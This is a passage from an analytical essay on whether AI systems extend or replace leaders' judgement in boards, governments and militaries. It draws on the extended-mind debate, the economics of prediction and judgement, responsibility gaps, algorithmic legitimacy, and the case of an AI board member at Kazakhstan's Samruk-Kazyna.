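Whether the thesis reaches that far depends on what the system contributes. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter at a diner's favourite restaurant might hold her beliefs about her favourite meals, and perhaps even her desires, and that a secretary, accountant or collaborator could hold other beliefs for her. An AI system could similarly hold a board's settled priorities and its members' reasons for them. But no director has previously endorsed the system's recommendation on a new question. If only what the directors have already endorsed can belong to the board's thinking, the recorded priorities could qualify,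 but the system's new weighing of lives in the city against lives in the villages could not. Without that requirement, the weighing might qualify too.

The requirement of automatic endorsement causes a different difficulty. Clark explains in *Memento's Revenge* that a person should usually accept the information without the critical scrutiny she would give another person's opinion. If Otto began to suspect that someone was tampering with his notebook and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Searching Google from a phone fails the same test. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the debate, suggests that Clark is uneasy because people have so little control over what others put online.

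The habit of automatically endorsing a system's output, which makes the system part of a leader's mind, also exposes her to its mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that language models tended to claim 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they were right, and conclude that people should not endorse the models' output automatically. They write that a language model that someone uses well "is consulted, not extended". They prefer the term "AI extenders", which comes from Hernández-Orallo and Vold and describes systems that add to people's abilities without requiring automatic endorsement.

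Automatic endorsement is not always over-reliance, however, since over-reliance involves accepting wrong output or delegating when one should not. Inga endorses her memory automatically, and this works well for her. A board might reasonably accept a system's count of occupied beds without checking and still examine its advice on closing the clinics. To trust the advice in the same way, the board would need evidence that the system advises well on such questions, which is much harder to collect than evidence about bed counts.

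The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that notebooks, unlike memories, lie in a shared space where other people can sabotage them, though *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* notes that he later softened this worry. Clark answered that the test is how much people actually guard against deception, and Otto has little reason to do so. But a general or a minister has enemies who would like to alter what she reads, and a company's strategists may depend on a vendor with interests of its own. If leaders take sensible precautions, their AI systems would usually not count as part of their minds by Clark's test.

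A leader who keeps only the final say, while a system supplies the facts, the framing and the options, keeps less of her judgement than it may seem. A supporter of human judgement might reply that the final say is all that matters. Keith Butler made a similar objection to the extended mind, arguing that control over thinking always stays inside the head. Clark responded by applying Butler's criterion within the head. If only the frontal lobes make final choices, the criterion would exclude the rest of the brain from the mind, including the long-term memories that shape those choices, so having the final say is only a small part of thinking.

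### Causing a thought and being part of it

The main objection to the extended mind would restore the distinction between the leader and her tools. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse its supporters of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that an object is part of a person's thinking because it is connected to that person. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, quotes their joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

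Adams and Aizawa also argue that marks on paper have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas thoughts have meaning without such agreement. Human memory, they add, follows regular patterns, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items on a list. They doubt that science will find patterns common to the use of notebooks, photo albums and every other memory aid. If they are right, Inga's remembering and Otto's use of his notebook are different kinds of process, even though both lead to the same walk.

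Clark says the notebook doesn't think, but neither does a single neuron, which still contributes to a system that does. He adds that some things in the head also get their meaning by convention, such as the overlapping circles people picture to solve a logic problem. He leaves it to research to find out whether inner and outer memory share useful patterns. The underlying dispute is whether a process counts as thinking because of how it works or because of how it helps guide what someone does.

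On Adams and Aizawa's view, an AI system that writes a strategy influences the leader's judgement from outside. If she adopts the strategy unread, the system has replaced her judgement, not extended it. This view avoids the awkward conclusion that judgement stays human when she delegates it, but it gives no reason why she should not delegate. On Clark's view, the judgement might be hers even if it is bad.

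In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly take in non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of the coming age. If he is right, a leader who thinks with an AI system is doing something ordinary, and it would be a mistake to object merely because part of the thinking happens outside her head. But she also needs to know which systems to trust and on which questions. That depends on each system's record, what is at stake and who could interfere with the system, whereas the conditions in Clark's earlier work describe how readily a person does trust something, not how readily she should.

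Some writers use the extended mind to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the five-step argument. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that if someone repeatedly relies on a system to develop ideas, the system may be participating in her thinking, so limits on it may be limits on how she can think. It adds that even if the system only supports her thinking from outside, anyone who disrupts it owes her a justification proportionate to her loss. A board member could use this argument to oppose a rule against relying on AI. Both sides can start from the idea that technology extends people, and they disagree because they add different claims about what people are owed.

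### What is left when the tool is gone

We can also ask what a leader can do without the tool, and we can answer that without settling where her mind ends. In a 2016 essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, used this question to divide thinking tools into complementary and competitive ones. An abacus is complementary because expert users build a model of it in their heads and can eventually work without it. He says much the same of slide rules and maps, and notes that Napoleon used maps extensively to arrive at new troop formations. He calls calculators, satellite navigation and machine-learning systems competitive because they amplify what people can do, but without them people are "no better than when we started".

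By that definition, competitive tools need not leave people worse than before, although Krakauer fears that recommender systems weaken the ability to explore options and exercise judgement. John Danaher, in a response published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, defines competitive tools as those that leave their users no better and possibly worse. He also doubts that there are only two kinds of tool. He thinks far better with a pen and notepad than without them, so he hasn't learned to do without them, but they don't do his thinking for him either.

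The evidence that Margondai and colleagues collect only partly fits Krakauer's division. Habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, as he might expect, though the association may have other causes. But two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators, one of his main examples of a competitive tool, improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Perhaps the pupils spent the time they saved on harder parts of the problems. In any case, a tool's effect on skill seems to depend on how people use it as well as on what kind of tool it is.

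Danaher discusses a deeper objection, that new tools change which skills are worth having. Someone with a to-do list has to write it, keep it and remember to look at it, which is different work from remembering the tasks. Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories, but few people now regret its adoption. Danaher accepts that this objection counts against sweeping attacks on competitive tools but doesn't think the history of writing settles the matter for AI. People found other valuable things to do with their minds when writing took over some of the work of memory. If machines became better than people at every kind of thinking, people might have nothing comparable to move to.

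For the hospital board, Krakauer's distinction is more useful than the word "extension", because complementary and competitive tools both extend the people who use them. Directors who test their own assumptions in a forecasting system may come to understand their region better. If they only read its recommendations, they could, over some years, lose the ability to frame the choice about the clinics themselves. The board could check for this loss by occasionally working through a decision without the system. But to treat the loss as a reason against delegation, it would have to explain why it needs the skill. It might need it to notice the system's errors, for example, or to govern when the system is unavailable.

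### What the argument needs besides the extension view

The argument can support its conclusion only with facts about a particular leader and system. The leader must set the aims and be able to recognise a bad recommendation and reverse a choice before it is too late. These conditions may hold for one use of AI and fail for another, even though both extend her means.

It also needs a reason why the judgement should be hers. Machines might be bad at judging, or the people affected by a decision might be entitled to a human who can answer for it. Danaher describes another possible reason, which he takes from Evan Selinger: some activities are valuable partly because a person is present and consciously performs them. His example is sending someone a message to say how much you love them. This may apply a little to a president's decision to send soldiers to war, since the soldiers could reasonably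 want her to have thought about it herself, but it applies much less to choosing a supplier.

Brey ends his paper by asking whether artefacts extend people in ways compatible with what they desire most, and what happens to personal autonomy when machines take over functions of the mind and body. His extension thesis is consistent with any answer. The case for keeping judgement human therefore needs an independent reason, and can be made from that reason without the extension view.

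## The case that machines predict but do not judge

One such reason would be that AI systems cannot judge, however well they forecast. The most exact version comes from economics. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, begin with the textbook account of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker must pick an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, *θ*. She receives a signal *s* about it and picks the action that maximises

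∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ*|*s*),

where *F*(*θ*|*s*) gives the probability of each state in the light of the signal and *u*(*x*, *θ*) is how good each action would be in each state. Better prediction improves *F*. Textbooks usually take *u* as given, but Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know it, and they call the work of finding out "judgment".

One example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If it knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the choice is easy. If it is unsure, it also needs to judge how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief, and a probability of fraud doesn't include that. Judgement in this sense covers how much outcomes matter, but not deciding which questions to ask.

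### The hospital's break-even figure

In a version of the hospital board's choice where nobody dies, closing the clinics is forecast to save 10 million a year and lengthen the journeys of 8,000 patients. That is a saving of 1,250 a year per affected patient, so closure is worth it only if the board values the added burden on each patient at less than that. The forecast does not contain this valuation.

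A more accurate forecast would not contain it either. If better data changed the forecast to 7,500 or 8,500 patients, the break-even figure would move to about 1,333 or 1,176, and the board would still have to decide whether the burden is above or below that figure.

The division itself involves a judgement, because an average treats the patients as interchangeable. Suppose 7,500 of them lose a few hours a year, which the directors value at 200 each, while 500 who need dialysis several times a week lose so much that the directors value the loss at 20,000 each. The total burden is then 11.5 million and closure is not worth it, even though the burden on fifteen patients in sixteen is far below the break-even figure. A director who thinks the group promised the towns a clinic might reject the whole calculation, because she doesn't regard a broken promise as one more loss to subtract.

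### Learning the weights

An AI system could look for the missing figure in the board's past decisions. Suppose the board once kept a clinic open at a cost of 900 per patient a year, and later closed another that would have cost 1,600. If the directors were applying one consistent valuation, it lies between 900 and 1,600. That range includes 1,250, so the past decisions don't settle the choice. But the system could narrow the range by asking the directors whether they would keep a clinic open at 1,100, or at 1,400.

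Agrawal and colleagues set this possibility aside in 2019 by assuming that only people can judge. They argued that, apart from rudimentary experiments, there was "no current way" for an AI to work out a person's payoffs. That argument depended on the technology of the time, and a language model can now conduct the interview with the directors and turn their answers into numbers.

The numbers are harder to interpret. The board may have kept the first clinic open to please a minister and closed the second because its only doctor retired, so different values could explain the same record. The directors' answers may also depend on how the system words its questions. Even a system that inferred the weights perfectly would only predict what the board would decide. That is useful to directors who want to be consistent, but less useful if they suspect they have undervalued the villages for years,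 because the record would then include that mistake.

People can also write their judgements into a machine in advance. Engineers can specify what a self-driving car should do in most situations, so once the car can predict which situation it is in, nobody has to judge on the spot. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines would take over the most common situations, where experience has shown what to do, and the rarest, where people know too little to do more than follow a default rule. People would keep the cases in between. Rare, complex decisions may therefore be easier to automate than some more common ones. For example, if nobody can predict the effects of closing a dozen clinics, the best available rule may be to change nothing, and a machine can follow that rule as well as a board can.

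### Why judgement might become scarcer

The economists expect cheaper prediction to make good judgement more valuable, because judging takes time. A forecast lets a board put all its effort into deciding what to do in the situation that will arise, instead of thinking through each one that might.

In their model, prediction and judgement strengthen each other only between two extremes. If judging is so slow that the board would rather leave things as they are, the forecast is worth nothing to it. If judging is so quick that the board could easily prepare for every situation, improving its judgement further makes the forecast less valuable.

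Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divide judgement into two skills. "Payoff judgment" is knowing which action suits a given situation. "Opportunity judgment" is noticing that something can be improved, which is closer to orientation. In the simplest version of their model, a worker spots an improvement in each round with probability *γ*, gains *M* from making it, and stops when she fails to spot one. Her expected total gain is *γM*/(1 − *γ*), which equals *M* when *γ* is 0.5 and 9*M* when *γ* is 0.9. A tool that adds the same amount to *M* for both workers is therefore worth nine times as much to the one with the higher *γ*.

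Better tools always make opportunity judgement more valuable. They may not do the same for payoff judgement, because people with a good tool may reduce their own effort so much that they succeed less often. The paper also treats generative AI as supplying aspects of both skills. If it does, judgement could become more valuable without human judgement becoming scarcer.

The evidence for the theory is thinner than its influence suggests. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, list strategic planning among the fields in which judgement is highly valuable and AI will make experts more productive. They compare two studies. In the first, an AI tool in a call centre raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices and low-skilled workers, but barely helped the most experienced. They think the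 workers had differed mainly in how well they could predict the best reply, which the tool now did for them. In the second, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI raised the output of the top tenth of scientists by 81 per cent and did little for the weakest. The explanation was that the best scientists could tell which of the AI's suggestions deserved an expensive laboratory test.

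The second study is not reliable evidence, because MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the veracity of the research. The call-centre study remains, but it shows AI replacing predictive skill and does not show that judgement becomes more valuable.

A smaller experiment offers some support. Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Agrawal and colleagues report that the tool made weaker debaters clearer and improved stronger debaters' credibility, rhetoric and refutation. They suggest that clarity is a matter of implementation and that the other three involve judgement, but the experiment did not measure judgement separately.

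### Data and aims in war

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who studies international security at Georgia Tech, apply the same theory to armies. They argue that machine predictions are useful only with good data and clear judgement. Businesses can often supply both, but in war one or both may be missing.

Either condition can fail without the other. An air-defence battery usually meets both, since its sensors track the incoming missile and everyone on its side wants to stop it. An army that wants warning of ambushes has a clear aim, but may have too few records of past ambushes for a system to learn from. A government may have excellent satellite images of a disputed border and still be divided over whether the territory is worth a war, a disagreement that more images would not settle.

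The data must also come from the activity being predicted. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of an earlier book by the three economists, warns against applying records of people driving Teslas to soldiers driving tanks in battle. Similarly, the hospital board has years of data on waiting times but none on the effects of closing a dozen clinics at once.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex as they try to cope with these problems. They also expect adversaries to target each other's data and judgement. If so, wars fought with AI would involve uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy rather than quick robotic victories.

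The argument that AI makes people more important in war depends on circumstances that can change. Better sensors could supply some of the missing data. Unclear aims are a problem for human commanders too. A general who does not know what her government wants can ask, and a well-designed system could also stop and ask.

### Novelty and opponents who react

Johnson goes further and denies that AI can reliably complement, let alone replace, commanders in understanding a strategic situation. His main reason is that orientation often involves something new. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a war with their nuclear weapons, so a system that advised on such a crisis would have to learn from simulations, which rest on people's guesses about how each side would behave.

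Opponents make this worse because, unlike a storm, they may change course in response to a forecast. Johnson quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that in war the will is directed at "an animate object that reacts". An enemy can feed a system false data, act in ways the system's training did not cover, or change the rules when the existing ones favour the other side. The hospital board faces a mild version of this if a rival chain waits for the board to announce the closures and then opens a clinic in the largest town.

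Johnson thinks people cope with novelty better than machines do because they use abductive reasoning (inferring the explanation that best accounts for the facts), reflect on their own thinking, and draw on intuition. He describes machine learning as filling gaps with patterns from past data.

The appeal to intuition is the weakest part of this case. Johnson says that human intuition depends on experience and memory, but no living commander has experienced a nuclear exchange. The economist Herbert Simon described expert intuition as the recognition of familiar patterns. If he was right, intuition should fail in the same unfamiliar situations as a machine's pattern recognition. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, argued that human intelligence is essentially prediction, though Agrawal and colleagues note that many neuroscientists and psychologists disagree. Still, anyone who contrasts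 human judgement with pattern recognition needs to explain what judgement involves besides recognising patterns.

Abduction is a better answer because it requires someone to come up with an explanation that the data do not contain. But Johnson was writing in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and was criticizing "static, pre-defined, and isolated algorithms". Language models now generate rival explanations for a set of facts, along with arguments about which fits best. Tests are needed to show how well they do this in strategic work. Johnson also counts the computer game StarCraft II among the controlled, static settings where AI excels, although its players have to act on incomplete information against opponents who react. A better contrast with war is that neither player can change the game's rules.

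Johnson calls several technical faults structural, meaning that engineers cannot simply patch them. These include misclassified data, vulnerability to manipulation and erratic behaviour in new situations. Human commanders also misread reports, fall for deception and behave erratically under stress, so the comparison between commanders and machines depends on how often and how badly each fails. In a shorter version of the argument for CSIS, a Washington think tank, he leaves open whether AI will keep trailing human intelligence or will match or surpass it.

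Some of his objections are unrelated to novelty. He asks which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, and when a state should seek peace instead of escalating. No forecast contains the answer to these questions, or to the one about the 1,250. He adds that an optimised algorithm cannot encode the range of things people care about, such as compassion and mercy.

His example is a "digital triage assistant" that a NATO command is developing with a team at Johns Hopkins University to help decide which of the wounded to treat first. Estimating who will survive is a prediction, but deciding whether a badly hurt civilian should wait behind a soldier with lighter wounds requires judgment. The assistant's ranking will reflect some answer to that question, even if nobody has thought about it. The example shows why people should set the priorities deliberately, but not that a machine would be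 unable to apply them.

### Theories that run ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg defend the human advantage in novel situations without relying on intuition. They argue that AI learns from past data, so its output tends to be backward-looking and imitative, whereas people can form a causal theory that conflicts with the available evidence and then look for new evidence. In one of their thought experiments, a language model is trained on everything written up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's answers would have contradicted Galileo.

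Their main historical example is powered flight. Around 1900, failed attempts and the opinions of eminent scientists were evidence against heavier-than-air flight. But the Wright brothers had a theory of what a flying machine would need. They broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each.

Felin and Holweg's argument applies well to strategy, because a new direction often has no track record. Suppose a director of the hospital group believes that rural patients come to the clinics because they trust particular nurses, and would be just as happy to see those nurses in a van. The group's data cannot confirm this if no nurse has ever worked from a van. The board can use the director's theory to decide which experiment to run, and a three-month trial in two villages would produce the missing data.

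However, successful theories are a biased sample. Many people have held on to a theory against the evidence and been wrong, including most of those who tried to fly before the Wrights. One famous success does not show that people can tell good contrarian theories from bad ones before the results come in, which is what Felin and Holweg need to show.

Learning from old texts also doesn't prevent a system from proposing something new. Those texts include many causal theories and accounts of how people tested them, and a system could combine them to suggest the nurse and the van. If it could also commission the trial and learn from the result, it would no longer depend on past data alone. The argument does apply when a board asks a system what usually happens to groups that close rural clinics and treats the answer as a strategy.

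### Judgement as more than calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum and Brian Cantwell Smith, both computer scientists, use "judgement" for something the economists' payoff function leaves out. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguishes deciding, which a computer can do by calculating, from choosing, which takes judgement. He thought people understand human affairs through having a body, growing up among others and living with human needs. Because a computer has a different history, he argued, its intelligence would be alien to human concerns, however great it became.

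On this view, a director on the hospital board who has waited with a sick parent for a bus knows something about an extra hour's journey that an AI system does not. But she can describe it, and so can thousands of patients. Weizenbaum's colleague John McCarthy asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. People put much of what they learn from living into words, and language models learn from those words. Weizenbaum could reply that describing grief is no substitute for having grieved. For this to count against delegation, he would have to show that lacking the experience leads to worse choices or matters for some other reason.

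Another of his reasons was that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can do them. This is a claim about what people owe each other, so no improvement in the machines would refute it.

Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Johnson cites, calls what computers do "reckoning". Smith defines judgement as deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone who judges knows that her description of the world is only a description, and she cares whether it is right. A reckoning system can process the figure of 8,000 patients without understanding that it stands for people. A director with judgement might wonder about people who have given up on seeing a doctor and so don't appear in the records, and would send someone to find out.

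Engineers can build some of this behaviour without settling whether a machine can care. They can design a system that looks for people missing from its data, and the board can test whether it finds them. On the view that performance matters more than reasoning, a system that passed would lack nothing important. A defender of Smith could answer that nobody can list in advance everything that needs checking, and that someone who cares about the patients will keep checking beyond any such list. This is a reason to expect a difference in unusual cases, though tests could contradict that prediction. Many human directors would not meet Smith's standard either.

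### Present limits and limits in principle

These arguments would need different answers, because only some of them claim that machines could never judge.

| Argument | Kind of limit | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Only people can work out payoffs (Agrawal and colleagues) | Present; an assumption of the model | A system that reliably learns what people value |
| War lacks good data and clear aims (Goldfarb and Lindsay) | Present; depends on the circumstances | Better data, and leaders who agree on their aims |
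| Machines cannot orient in new, hostile situations (Johnson) | Presented as structural, but mostly about the AI of 2022 | Good results against opponents who adapt |
| Learning from past data cannot produce new theories (Felin and Holweg) | In principle for that method, not for every machine | Systems that form theories and test them |
| Reckoning is not judgement (Smith) | Current approaches to AI | Systems that hold themselves answerable to the world |
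| A machine cannot share human concerns (Weizenbaum) | In principle | Evidence that good choices do not require shared experience |
| A forecast does not contain the value of its outcomes | In principle | Nothing, but it applies to human forecasts too |

Claims about AI's current limits have quickly become outdated. To support their view that AI is prediction, Agrawal and colleagues quoted a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that nearly all recent progress consisted of turning an input into "some simple response". A language model still generates text by predicting what comes next, but the text can be a full strategy that includes a ranking of the options and reasons for it, so calling the process prediction tells us little about what it can produce. Overconfident claims about machines have become outdated too. Hospitals still train radiologists, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey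 Hinton said in 2016 that it was no longer worth doing so.

The economists have partly revised their position. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) gives human geniuses only a comparative, short-run advantage on the questions furthest from existing knowledge. But according to a summary of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal still holds that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

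The limit in the table's last row holds no matter how good the systems become. The value placed on a longer journey has to come from something other than the forecast, though not necessarily from a person. An AI system could apply a value that its developers trained into it, or one that it inferred from the board's records, and close the clinics on that basis. The directors would then need a reason to let the system decide what happens to the villages using that value instead of their own.

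## The case from responsibility and legitimacy

Even if a system had better values and forecasts than the directors did, they would still have some reasons to make the decision themselves. These reasons concern who answers for a choice, who can challenge it and whose aims it serves.

### Someone to answer for the decision

If the hospital group closes its clinics and fifteen more people a year die in the countryside, their families will want someone to explain the choice, take the blame if it was wrong and make amends. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that neither can rightly be held responsible or liable for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict how it will behave. He dismissed giving up such machines as unrealistic, which left society with a "responsibility gap".

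In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He held that nobody should use a weapon in war unless someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, and that punishing a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

Matthias moves too quickly from "nobody could predict it" to "nobody is responsible." Many legal systems make a dog's owner pay when it bites someone, even if she had no reason to expect it, and employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes. A board that installs a system knowing it to be unpredictable has chosen to take that risk and can answer for that choice. Legislators could remove any doubt by making whoever deploys a system liable for the harm it does. Companies can also act without waiting for a law. Yahnite (2026), in *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, wants boards to name a human owner for every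 important AI project. She sells leadership and AI services to businesses, so she has an interest in the advice, but following it would at least let people know whom to ask.

Liability determines who pays, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can explain the decision. Suppose a bereaved son asks the chair of the hospital group why it put a cancer ward ahead of his village. She can explain why she trusted the AI system, perhaps because it had done well in tests. But unless she has worked through the choice herself, she can't explain why this way of weighing the lives was right. She may also be blamed for a decision she had no real power to change.

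Ministers have long signed plans that their officials wrote, and chief executives have long adopted strategies from consultants. But a minister can question an official, who risks her career if she misleads him. A language model can answer questions too, often more patiently, but it has no career to lose, although its owners can retrain it or switch it off. Retraining might work better than dismissing an official if the point of blame is to prevent the next mistake, but it doesn't provide the acknowledgement that someone harmed by a plan may be owed by a person who could have chosen differently.

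The philosopher John Danaher has argued that a responsibility gap can be welcome when every option is tragic, because it spares people the burden of choosing. The hospital board's choice between lives in the city and lives in the villages is nearly that tragic. But the gap relieves only the directors, and it leaves families with nobody to hold responsible.

Keeping a human answerable also leads to worse results if the system really is better. Suppose the directors' own plan would save ten fewer people a year than the system's. Those ten could complain that they died so that other people would have someone to blame. Nobody can identify them, so their complaint is unlikely to be heard, but it is no weaker for that. A worse decision wrongs the people it harms, whether a person or a system makes it. Answerability should therefore be weighed against results, and it should count for more when the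 system's advantage is small or nobody can confirm it in advance.

### Contesting the people who set the direction

Legitimacy gives governments the right to make rules and force people who disagree to obey them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argued that governing by algorithm puts this legitimacy at risk. He used "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people can do within it. A tax office would fit this definition if its software picked whom to audit and the staff merely carried out the audits.

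Danaher built his argument on one about experts by the philosopher David Estlund. If political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, then it seems that those people should rule. Estlund called this "epistocracy" and rejected it, because he thought that a procedure is legitimate only if its reasons make sense to the people who have to live under it. Danaher's version runs as follows:

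1. A legitimate procedure lets people take part in public decisions and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

The conclusion holds even if the algorithms decide well. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a saucepan. The workers know this saves room, but they can't find anything unless the software guides them. He feared that public decision-making would also shift from systems people can follow to ones they can't.

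In Danaher's view, a person against whom the state is using force needs more than a rough idea of how such a system works. A taxpayer might know that the software looks for likely evaders without knowing which details of her return set it off. Danaher argues that if citizens are moral equals, they must be able to examine and dispute the factors that count against them, though not every line of code. He thinks designers will struggle to provide this because companies and agencies keep many systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers cannot always interpret, and each new algorithm depends on many others. Since he wrote, language models have made it easy to get an explanation in plain words, but a citizen can use that explanation to dispute a decision only if it includes the factors that actually produced the result.

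Danaher's first premise is easier to challenge than his second. Few voters can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, yet many people regard independent central banks as legitimate. This comparison would not trouble Danaher, because he also objects to handing political authority to an expert elite. But anyone who accepts the central bank and rejects the algorithm needs to identify a relevant difference between them. One possible difference is that a governor must defend her decisions before parliament, which brings the argument back to answerability.

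A critic could also say that opacity does harm only when it stops people from using their rights, such as the right to appeal. A government could then keep the system and guarantee appeals. Voters could also remove the politicians who installed the system, and the next government could switch it off. This would let people contest the system indirectly, but only while the next government could still manage without it.

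Danaher thinks both the results of a procedure and its fairness matter. He rejects purely procedural views because they could justify a process that treats everyone with respect and predictably ends in disaster. Algorithms could, for example, help understaffed tax agencies catch more evasion, and the recovered money would pay for public services. He also takes seriously law professor Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, although he notes that programmers can build the same bias into the software. He examines ways to keep people involved, beginning with human review of algorithms, but concludes pessimistically that none of them is likely to be enough alone.

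The argument applies best to states, because it is about coercion. The rural patients never elected the hospital board and cannot remove it, so by this standard they lose little if a machine replaces it. Employees and shareholders can leave a company whose direction they dislike more easily than soldiers can leave an army. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (2026), a review of 62 works on strategy and AI that has not been peer-reviewed, applies a version of the concern to firms. It concludes that the task is to keep decision rights, oversight and the ability to contest decisions strong when algorithms take part, rather than to defend purely human strategy.

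### Whose aims they are

On this argument, a group's aims are its own only if its members decide them, and a more accurate prediction of what they would decide is no substitute. A group might therefore lack aims of its own even if everyone can question its AI system and switch it off. Suppose the system infers from the hospital board's record that the group exists to be the countryside's provider of last resort, and the directors would have agreed if asked. They still haven't decided it, just as a ballot filled in by a friend isn't the voter's own, even if the friend correctly predicted the voter's choice.

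This reason applies to fewer decisions than the others. It applies to deciding what the hospital group owes the rural towns, but hardly to choosing an ambulance route, where the group already has an aim.

The obvious objection is that groups have long taken their aims from outside. Charities follow the wishes of founders who died centuries ago, and a recruit who joins a regiment does not help to choose its purpose. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) describes an extreme case, in which a wise "lawgiver" drafts a people's laws. Rousseau noted that many Greek cities gave this work to foreigners, but he insisted that the lawgiver should have no power to enact the laws, because only the people's free vote could make them binding. If he was right, members can let someone else write their aims as long as they adopt those aims themselves. An AI system could then draft a statement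 of what the hospital group is for, and the members could make it theirs by debating and voting on it. The argument would rule out only an arrangement in which the system's answer took effect without the members adopting it.

It also leaves open who the members are. If eleven directors settle the aims of a group with thousands of staff and patients, most of the people involved have not authored those aims. Authorship matters more to the people who choose than to those who live with the result. A patient who loses her clinic, for example, is unlikely to be consoled by the directors' sincerity.

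### What company law and military rules require

Company law usually restricts who may hold office more tightly than how much that person may rely on others. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the corporation statute requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers, or outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Because the protection for advice refers to persons, a director who relied directly on an AI system might not qualify for it. A director who relied on an officer's report would have a better claim, even if the officer had used the same system to write it.

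Delaware's rules therefore guarantee that shareholders have a human to sue or remove, but not that this human has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

Not every legal system requires directors to be human. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that some allow one company to serve as a director of another, including under the rules of the Astana International Financial Centre, a special zone in Kazakhstan. A company has no conscience, but it can own property and pay damages. AI systems have no such legal standing in Kazakhstan, so legislators who wanted an answerable AI director would first have to create that standing.

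Military rules allow more delegation to machines than their wording suggests. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, so it allows systems like Phalanx, which fire under conditions that a commander sets in advance. It also covers only weapons, so it does not stop a headquarters from asking an AI system which campaign to fight.

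In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment without a treaty or inspections. It also left both countries free to use AI in the warning systems that would inform such a decision, and a president might have only minutes to judge what those systems showed. The need for someone to answer for the decision does not explain the commitment well, because after a nuclear war there might be few people left to demand an explanation. Fear of an irreversible technical error explains it better, but that fear is about how well machines perform, so better machines could reduce it.

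### An AI director in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan tested the rule about natural persons when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, put the AI system SKAI on its board. According to Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, the fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. The board sets the price of new shares, approves large borrowings and decides whether to transfer a quarter or more of the fund's assets into other companies. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's report for 2025, shows that the government approves the overall development strategy. SKAI is one of eight board members, and the prime minister is the chairman.

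At its first meeting, SKAI mainly reported figures to the board. According to the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, these included the fund's purchases from domestic producers, which reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75 per cent on the year before. By early January 2026, SKAI had attended six meetings, each with three to seven agenda items. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes the fund's head of digitalisation as saying that SKAI gives an opinion on each item and had voted for practically all of them, as had the other directors.

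Votes like these reveal little about SKAI's influence. Its opinions may have persuaded the others, or it may have learned, from the board's past decisions, to agree with whatever management proposed. Either way, a unanimous result would have been the same without its vote. Nothing in this record shows that SKAI set a direction the humans on the board would not have chosen.

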